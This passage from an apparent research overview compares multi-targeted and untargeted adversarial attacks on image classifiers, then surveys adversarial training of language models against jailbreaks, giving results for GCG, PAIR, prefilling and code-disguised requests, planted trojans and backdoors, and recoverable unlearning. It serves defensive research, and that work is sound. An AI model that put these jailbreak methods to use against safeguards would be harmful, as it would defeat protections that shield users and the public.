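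| Network | Accuracy, untargeted | Accuracy, multi-targeted | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, Qin and colleagues | 55.26% | 49.79% | 5.47 |
| Local linearity regularizer, Qin and colleagues | 54.95% | 52.81% | 2.14 |
| TRADES, Qin and colleagues | 51.65% | 50.53% | 1.12 |
| Extra unlabelled data, Uesato and colleagues | 61.10% | 56.30% | 4.80 |

The drops differ enough between methods to change the ranking. Plain adversarial training looks like the best of the first three methods under the untargeted attack, 3.6 points ahead of TRADES, but it is the worst of the three under the multi-targeted attack.

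Both teams gave each target 20 starts of 200 steps, so the multi-targeted attack used nine times as much computation as the untargeted one. Gowal and colleagues removed that advantage by giving both attacks the same total number of steps. The multi-targeted attack was still stronger on all four CIFAR-10 networks, including the 106-layer network from Uesato and colleagues. On three of the four, attacking only the two highest-scoring wrong classes clearly beat the untargeted attack.

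But the advantage can be small. With 180,000 steps per image, a multi-targeted attack lowered accuracy from 44.51% to 44.05% on a network from Mądry and colleagues, and from 53.70% to 53.07% on the published TRADES network. On MNIST the untargeted attack was slightly stronger, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43%. Gowal and colleagues found that this MNIST network behaves much less linearly near its images than the CIFAR-10 networks do. An attack on it is therefore more likely to get stuck on the way to any class, so running the search from many starting points helps more than trying many targets.

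Common checks for gradient masking can miss errors that a multi-targeted attack finds. Uesato and colleagues also ran SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from the model's outputs instead of computing it. The model's accuracy was 64.9% under SPSA and 61.10% under untargeted PGD, and they took SPSA's weaker result as evidence against masking. Yet the multi-targeted attack lowered accuracy by another 4.8 points. They plotted the loss around four images where only that attack had succeeded, and found a rather smooth surface that sloped away from the error across much of the area inside the budget, as in the example with the cow.

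### AutoAttack

Most of the robust accuracies in recent papers come from AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein designed to work without tuning. It combines four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them succeeds.

| Attack | Target | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD with cross-entropy | None | 1 run of 100 steps |
| Auto-PGD with a logit-ratio loss | Nine classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
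| FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error | Nine classes in turn | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients | None | 5,000 queries |

Auto-PGD sets its own step size, starting at 2ε, and checks its progress at intervals. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step size and continues from the best point so far.

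The logit-ratio loss for a target t is

−[z(y) − z(t)] / [z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2]

where z₍₁₎, z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ are the highest, third-highest and fourth-highest logits. For logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0, with the first class correct and the second as the target, the loss is −2/3.5, or −0.57. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves it at −0.57. A network therefore cannot make this gradient vanish just by being very confident, as it can with cross-entropy.

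AutoAttack's targeted attacks aim at the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the clean image. These are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but 9 of 999 on ImageNet. If an image can be pushed only into a class outside those nine, AutoAttack finds the error only if one of its two untargeted attacks reaches that class, or a targeted attack reaches it while aiming at another.

Croce and Hein chose the targeted form of the logit-ratio attack after comparing it with the untargeted form. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted form gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 comparisons, by 0.4 to 12.5 points. It used nine runs per image and the untargeted form used five, so the extra computation may explain some of the difference. On MNIST, the targeted form was weaker on six of nine networks.

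Changing an attack's loss can lower measured robust accuracy more than adding targets does. Wang and Zhang trained on attacks towards the most likely wrong class and reported 58.6% robust accuracy for one of their networks. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy gave a similar figure, 59.09%. Switching to the untargeted logit-ratio attack lowered this by almost 19 points, to 40.33%, and adding targets lowered it by fewer than 7 more, to 33.61%. The full AutoAttack lowered it to 29.35%.

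Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published networks whose outputs involve no randomness. For 48 of them, it found lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for 13 of those the difference was more than ten percentage points. The exception was a network from Qin and colleagues, who had already tested it with a multi-targeted attack of 36,000 steps per image. They reported 52.81%, and AutoAttack found 52.84%.

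### Nearly the same result from one search

Searching separately for each target class is slow, so researchers have looked for a single search that works almost as well. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* switched between cross-entropy and another loss during one run, which lowered robust accuracy by a further 1.05 to 1.39 points on average. In April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity applied a similar idea to Auto-PGD in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*. Their attack initialises the search with cross-entropy and uses the untargeted logit-ratio loss for the rest. An improved version first spends a few steps moving away from the model's tenth most likely class.

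| Network | Untargeted logit-ratio attack | Improved hybrid | Targeted logit-ratio attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 68.23% in 276 s | 67.44% in 275 s | 67.29% in 1,938 s |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-70-16 | 71.61% in 1,374 s | 70.74% in 1,372 s | 70.73% in 9,897 s |
| SVHN (house numbers), WideResNet-28-10 | 66.21% in 739 s | 64.72% in 742 s | 64.02% in 4,965 s |

The hybrid came within 0.2 points of the targeted attack on eleven of the twelve networks tested; on the SVHN network, the gap was 0.7. All twelve were robust networks that other teams had already tested thoroughly. A new defence might mask its gradients in ways that these networks do not, so the hybrid looks better suited to frequent checks during development than to the final test. It also gives only one total, which does not show which classes an attack can reach.

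### A table by true class and target

To find the open classes, an engineer needs results for each pair of true class and target:

1. Take the test images that the model classifies correctly, and run an untargeted attack on them from several random starts. If doubling the number of steps lowers accuracy noticeably, the search was too short.
2. Run a targeted attack on each image towards every wrong class.
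3. Record every wrong class that any search produced for an image, even if that search was aiming at another class.
4. For each true class, work out the share of images that reached each wrong class, and the share that reached at least one.

The made-up results below are for 100 images of each of five classes:

| True class | → pig | → cow | → dog | → truck | → airliner | Any wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
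| Pig | – | 34% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 34% |
| Cow | 3% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 3% |
| Dog | 0% | 1% | – | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Truck | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 1% | 1% |
| Airliner | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | – | 0% |

The 20 cells for wrong classes average 2%, so an attack on random targets would succeed 2% of the time. The last column averages 7.8%, which is the error rate under the multi-targeted attack. An engineer could see from the worst cell, but not from either average, that an attacker can make the model classify a third of the pigs as cows.

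If a model was trained only on attacks targeting "airliner", the rate in that column should be low. The other columns show whether the protection spread to other targets. Comparing them with the same columns for a model trained on untargeted attacks would show how much protection was lost by training on a single target.

An untargeted attack cannot fill the table, because it shows only the class each search ended in, not the others it could have reached. *One-Index Vector Quantization Based Adversarial Attack on Image Classification* (2024) maps the outcomes of successful CIFAR-10 attacks by original and resulting class, and finds that cats and dogs are easily swapped. Such a map also depends on the attack's settings. In *Almost for Free* (2026), 39.1% of the successful untargeted attacks on an ImageNet network ended at "window screen". When the attack could distort the images more, "swing"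 was the most common outcome, at 20.1%, and "window screen" became rare.

Attack success varies widely with the source and target classes. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked a CIFAR-100 network towards five targets, and success ranged from 14.6% for "road" to 95.3% for "bicycle". Success can also differ between the two directions of a pair. Li and Li got an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network to classify 76.7% of planes as cars but only 54.1% of cars as planes.

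A full table is practical for CIFAR-10, which has 90 cells and 1,000 test images per class. ImageNet has 999,000 cells, and Qin and colleagues left out the multi-targeted test there because it could take several days on 50 GPUs, even with only 1,000 images. An engineer can instead attack the highest-scoring wrong classes, plus a random sample of the others to check whether the shortcut misses many successful attacks.

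The worst cell of a very large table is also partly due to luck. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images per class, so if the true success rate were 2% in every cell, about six cells would still have measured rates of 16% or more by chance. Merging similar classes, such as dog breeds, helps, as does picking the worst cell on one half of the images and measuring it again on the other half.

### Should training use many targets too?

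A multi-targeted attack finds errors that an untargeted one misses, so it might also produce better training images, but it requires much more computation. With a ten-step attack, each batch takes 11 passes through the network, counting the weight update. Attacking nine targets takes 91 passes, about eight times as many. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a CIFAR-10 network in about an hour and a half on 32 TPU cores. With nine targets, this would take about 12 hours. On ImageNet, a two-step attack on all 999 wrong classes would take 1,999 passes instead of 3. Attacking only the top two classes is more realistic, at about twice the usual computation for a ten-step attack.

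No direct comparison of multi-targeted and untargeted training seems to exist. The closest evidence comes from the same 2020 study, which changed the loss that the training attack maximises. The weaker test in the table is a 40-step attack on the margin loss, and the stronger test combines two forms of Auto-PGD with a multi-targeted attack.

| Loss in the training attack | Clean accuracy | Weaker test | Stronger test |
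|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 84.85% | 53.87% | 50.80% |
| Margin | 85.12% | 54.72% | 48.79% |

Training with the margin loss gave a less robust network than training with cross-entropy, even though the margin loss matches errors more exactly. The weaker test made the margin-loss network look more robust. With half a million extra photographs, the gap between the two tests grew to 6.35 points, which Gowal and colleagues interpret as gradient masking. Uesato and colleagues also trained with the margin loss, which may explain part of the 4.8 points that their network lost to the multi-targeted attack.

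A multi-targeted training attack would normally use the same margins, one class at a time. It might cause the same masking, or its more thorough search might prevent it. Any benefit may be small, since the 2020 study found no significant improvement from training attacks with more than ten steps. However, raising the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 9.6/255 increased robust accuracy at 8/255 from 50.80% to 51.81%, and weight averaging added 1.41 points, both with almost no extra computation.

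## Do the same reasons hold for language models?

For an image classifier, every label except the true one is an error, so an untargeted attack covers every wrong class. A language model answers in text, and most departures from the reply an engineer wants are harmless. This weakens the case for untargeted attacks, and the best-known training methods for language models use targeted ones. These methods still leave some of the exposure seen in image models, since their protection carries over fairly well to new harmful requests but much less reliably to new ways of asking.

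### What counts as an error in text

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and writes its reply one token at a time. The log-probability of a whole reply y to a prompt x is a sum over its tokens:

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁰ different 20-token replies, so nobody can run a separate attack towards each one.

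Most of the research concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to comply with a harmful request it was trained to refuse. The correct reply is then a refusal, and an untargeted attack makes that refusal less likely. It can do so by producing nonsense or a differently worded refusal. Suppose two perturbations of the same request give these made-up probabilities:

| | The trained refusal | Nonsense or another refusal | Harmful reply | Loss of the trained refusal |
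|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation A | 1% | 98% | 1% | 4.61 |
| Perturbation B | 30% | 10% | 60% | 1.20 |

An untargeted attack picks A, where the model almost never does harm, and an attack aimed at the harmful reply picks B. The untargeted attack therefore misses the error here, whereas the targeted attack missed it with the pig photograph.

*Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a classifier, which should give the same label when the input changes slightly, with a language model, which should avoid harmful output whatever the prompt. For a language model, a "targeted" attack therefore aims at a particular unwanted behaviour, usually specified by a written example of a compliant answer to the request.

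Lowering the probability of one such answer is not enough, as *MixAT* (2025) points out, because the set of possible outputs has no bound. The usual training loss therefore has two parts. If y is the refusal, ŷ the harmful reply and δ the perturbation that the attack found, the loss is

−log p(y | x + δ) + log p(ŷ | x + δ)

The first term protects against more than the named reply, because if the model refuses with 95% probability, all other replies together have at most 5%. But this protection covers only the altered prompts that training finds, and another attack may find different ones. Engineers usually add a third term, computed on ordinary conversations, to keep the model from refusing everything.

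### Latent adversarial training without a target

Text has no equivalent of moving a pixel by 8/255, because there is no token slightly to one side of another. Latent adversarial training changes the model's activations instead, which are the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let f stand for the layers before the attack and g for the layers after it. The untargeted version, which Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) studied in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, minimises over θ the average of

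max L(g(f(x) + δ), y), taken over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Casper and colleagues reasoned that inner layers represent concepts more compactly than the input does, so searching over changes to the activations there may trigger failures that nobody has found a prompt for. Some of the altered activations don't correspond to any real input.

They tested an ImageNet classifier, a text classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, and the chat model Llama-2-7B. They first planted eight trojans (hidden triggers that cause a fixed wrong response) in each model. They then fine-tuned each model on clean data with one of three kinds of perturbation: latent attacks, attacks on the input (or, for text, on the word embeddings), or random latent noise.

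Each method was scored by plotting clean performance against robustness across many runs and measuring the area under the best results. On ImageNet, with 18 types of attack not used in training, latent attacks improved this area by 68% more than input attacks did. For the text classifier, the advantage was only 1.1%.

Results for text generation were mixed. Casper and colleagues measured general ability as the loss on held-out desirable replies. On one dataset, latent attacks gave a better trade-off than embedding attacks between keeping those replies and forgetting undesirable ones. On another, the two methods were about equal. Latent attacks removed trojans better than embedding attacks on one dataset and worse on the other, even with the same trojans. In some runs, all three methods, even random noise, made a trojan more entrenched. The study did not test jailbreaks.

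### Latent adversarial training towards a harmful reply

Later that year, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the attack a target. It now looks for the δ that minimises L(g(f(x) + δ), ŷ), the loss of the harmful reply. In their jailbreak experiments the attack also lowers the probability of the refusal, so its full loss is

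−log p(ŷ | x, δ) − log[1 − p(y | x, δ)]

They attacked four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and its word embeddings, and compared the result with that of refusal training without perturbations. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and the other rows give the share of harmful requests that succeeded.

| Test | Original model | Refusal training | Refusal training with attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
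| MMLU | 63.8% | 63.9% | 61.3% |
| Requests rewritten by another model (PAIR) | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Reply begun by the attacker (prefilling) | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |
| Tokens found by gradient-guided search (GCG) | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| Many examples in the prompt, with GCG | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |

The attacks took nine times as much computation and lowered the MMLU score by about 2.5 points. The model still complied with 99.8% of harmless requests. The last column combines embedding and latent attacks, so it does not isolate the effect of the latent attacks.

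The success rates depend on the language model that judges the replies. With a different judge, PAIR succeeded against the original model 54.0% of the time instead of 8.9%. Even with the stricter judge, Sheshadri and colleagues estimate that in some cases most of the counted successes may be false alarms. *Training with Honeypots* (Simko, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) also reports that automated judges often flag vague or useless replies as harmful. Comparisons under one judge are therefore more reliable than the absolute success rates.

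Sheshadri and colleagues also replaced the targeted attack with an untargeted one that only steers the model away from refusing. Robustness was similar or slightly worse against most attacks, but much worse against prefilling and GCG. The untargeted version did less damage to general ability.

On CIFAR-10, by contrast, random targets preserved more clean accuracy and gave less robustness. The two results are consistent if the outcome depends on how often the training attack finds a real error. The untargeted attack finds more of these errors in a classifier, and the targeted attack probably finds more in a chat model. However, the text result comes from a single model.

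Targeting a specific behaviour also helps when the trigger is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five models with planted backdoors to prefer harmless replies, using a separate set of harmful text and no triggers. In one model, the average safety score with the trigger present was −12.90 before training and −8.71 after ordinary preference training. With targeted latent attacks, it rose to 2.66, and the MMLU score fell by less than one point.

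### Perturbing word embeddings

A language model first turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) perturbs these embeddings, changing each one by at most ε in the 2-norm. It uses ten gradient steps to find perturbations that push the model towards a harmful reply.

The embedding attack takes far less computation than searching for real text. R2D2, an earlier method from Mazeika and colleagues, trains on token strings found by GCG and needs 2,570 passes through the network for each adversarial example, compared with 20 for the embedding attack.

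Xhonneux and colleagues tried two training losses. CAT uses the two-part loss above plus a term for ordinary conversations. CAPO needs no ordinary conversations. It compares the model in training, under attack, with the original model on the unaltered prompt. If h is how much the log-probability of the refusal has gained on that of the harmful reply, CAPO minimises

(h − 1/(2β))²

With β = 0.25, the loss is lowest at h = 2, so training stops widening the gap there. This makes the model less likely to start refusing everything.

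| Model and training | MMLU | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini, original | 69.4% | 25% | 12.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAT | 67.3% | 5% | 2.5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-Mini, CAPO | 67.2% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B, original | 54.3% | 87.5% | 65% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B, CAT | 50.7% | 17.5% | 0% | 77.5% |

The last three columns give attack success on 40 harmful requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. All three attacks use real text, which the training never did. Protection carried over well to GCG and AutoDAN (a search for readable jailbreaks), but CAT did little against PAIR. Training also harmed the models more than their MMLU scores show. On a test of conversation quality scored out of ten, Mistral fell from 6.74 to 5.81, and Phi-3-Mini with CAT answered 65% of a set of plainly harmless requests, down from 97.5%.

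The gain depended on the perturbations. Training with the same kind of loss but no attack lowered the GCG success rate on a small Gemma model by 2.5 points, compared with 52.5 for CAPO. Training with a one-step attack lowered it by 62.5 points, which is surprising because one-step training fails badly on images at the usual perturbation budget. Xhonneux and colleagues ran that test on only one model with one attack, so one-step training could still fail in other settings.

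*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses why robustness to embedding changes should extend to text prompts, with proofs for simplified linear transformers. In *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026) try to refine the method by giving harder adversarial examples more weight in the loss, much as the untargeted gradient gives more weight to more likely wrong classes.

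### Does protection reach other requests?

Training against one set of harmful replies protects against others. When Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) removed the test requests from their training data in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, targeted latent training still lowered the average harmfulness of Qwen2.5-7B's replies from 29.4 to 10.2 on a scale of 0 to 100. But the test requests probably involve similar kinds of harm to the training requests, so this is an easier test than attacking an image classifier towards a class that training never targeted.

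*Latent Personality Alignment* (2026) goes further by leaving harmful requests out of training. It trains the model to keep its answers to 66 statements about personality traits unchanged under latent attacks, so every harmful request is new at test time. The paper argues that this makes protection more general.

Protection can also carry over to a different form of test and still be easy to undo. Sheshadri and colleagues used documents to train the model Zephyr-7B to forget hazardous biology, then tested it with multiple-choice questions. Its score fell from 62.5% to 37.4% with ordinary unlearning and to 26.9% with targeted latent attacks, close to the 25% expected from guessing. After they repeatedly retrained each version on two of the forgotten examples, the scores rose to 63.0% and 55.4% respectively, so much of the knowledge was evidently still recoverable.

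### Does it reach other ways of asking?

The gaps are larger for language models. Xhonneux and colleagues found that models trained on blunt commands tended to refuse harmless requests in the same style, yet complied with harmful ones phrased politely. An R2D2 model that GCG never broke answered only 42.5% of the harmless commands but complied with 12.5% of the polite harmful requests.

*MixAT* found a similar split between types of attack on Zephyr-7B. After training on paraphrased requests, PAIR succeeded 15% of the time and GCG 55%. After training on embedding attacks, PAIR succeeded 55% of the time and GCG 12.5%. Training with the embedding attack applied on top of the paraphrases brought PAIR down to 0% and kept GCG at 12.5%. The share of requests broken by at least one of seven attacks was 77.5% and 67.5% for the separate methods and 15% for the combination.

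Hu and colleagues then found an attack that got past the combination too. They used a diffusion language model, which can work backwards from a harmful reply to natural-sounding prompts that might have led to it. The table gives success rates on Llama-3-8B for 100 harmful requests.

| Training | GCG | Many random variations | Prompts from the diffusion model | Any of five attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
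| None | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Embedding attacks (CAT) | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Targeted latent attacks | 9% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Paraphrases and GCG with embedding attacks (MixAT) | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| Diffusion prompts with embedding attacks (DAT) | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Training on diffusion prompts alone protected well against similar prompts but poorly against random variations, and training on embedding attacks had the opposite weakness. A varied set of prompts evidently misses the worst changes near each prompt, while a search close to each training prompt misses prompts worded very differently. DAT, Hu and colleagues' method, combines diffusion prompts with embedding attacks, and it left a worst-case rate of 18% on Qwen2.5-14B.

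DAT's lead is partly due to its training prompts coming from the same generator as the hardest test. Against the other four attacks, it did about as well as CAT. DAT also made the models answer fewer safe but suspicious-looking requests. The share they answered fell from 66.0% to 46.4% for Llama and from 74.8% to 46.4% for Qwen.

### Many directions instead of one reply

Chen and colleagues attribute these gaps partly to the targets. An attack that always pushes towards a fixed written answer tends to produce direct compliance, whereas real jailbreaks also work through role-play, other languages or computer code. Their attack has no target reply and instead learns directions v₁ to v_K. It adds each direction in turn to an early layer's activations and measures the average shift cₖ this causes in a later layer across many harmful requests. It then maximises the nuclear norm (the sum of the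 singular values) of the matrix [c₁, …, c_K].

The nuclear norm is larger when the shifts are large and point in different directions. Two shifts of length 1 have a nuclear norm of √2, or about 1.41, if they point in the same direction, and 2 if they are at right angles. The model is then trained to refuse under each direction.

The table compares this with targeted latent training. The last column gives the share of harmless but borderline requests that the model refused.

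| Model | Training | Average harmfulness, seven attacks | Requests disguised as code | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 29.4 | 23.3 | 5.6% |
| | Targeted | 10.2 | 19.9 | 21.5% |
| | Target-free | 4.1 | 6.3 | 12.5% |
| Llama-3-8B | None | 15.7 | 22.3 | 10.0% |
| | Targeted | 6.6 | 19.2 | 38.4% |
| | Target-free | 4.2 | 8.3 | 19.5% |
| Mistral-7B | None | 50.8 | 25.9 | 1.2% |
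| | Targeted | 12.7 | 22.8 | 4.7% |
| | Target-free | 5.3 | 8.9 | 4.2% |

Targeted training lowered average harmfulness by more than half on every model but hardly helped against requests disguised as code. This weakness is the closest match in text to the vulnerability of a classifier trained on one target. The target-free version removed most of it and scored 0.5 to 1.7 points higher on general academic tests.

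This is consistent with Sheshadri and colleagues' finding that targeted attacks beat untargeted ones, because their untargeted attack pushed away from the refusal along a single path, while Chen and colleagues push along many paths that they force to differ. In another test, on Qwen, the 64 most dissimilar directions worked as well as all 512, and both beat a single targeted direction. Chen and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than number. A set of 64 similar directions would have tested that more directly, since the single direction differed from the larger sets in both number and target.
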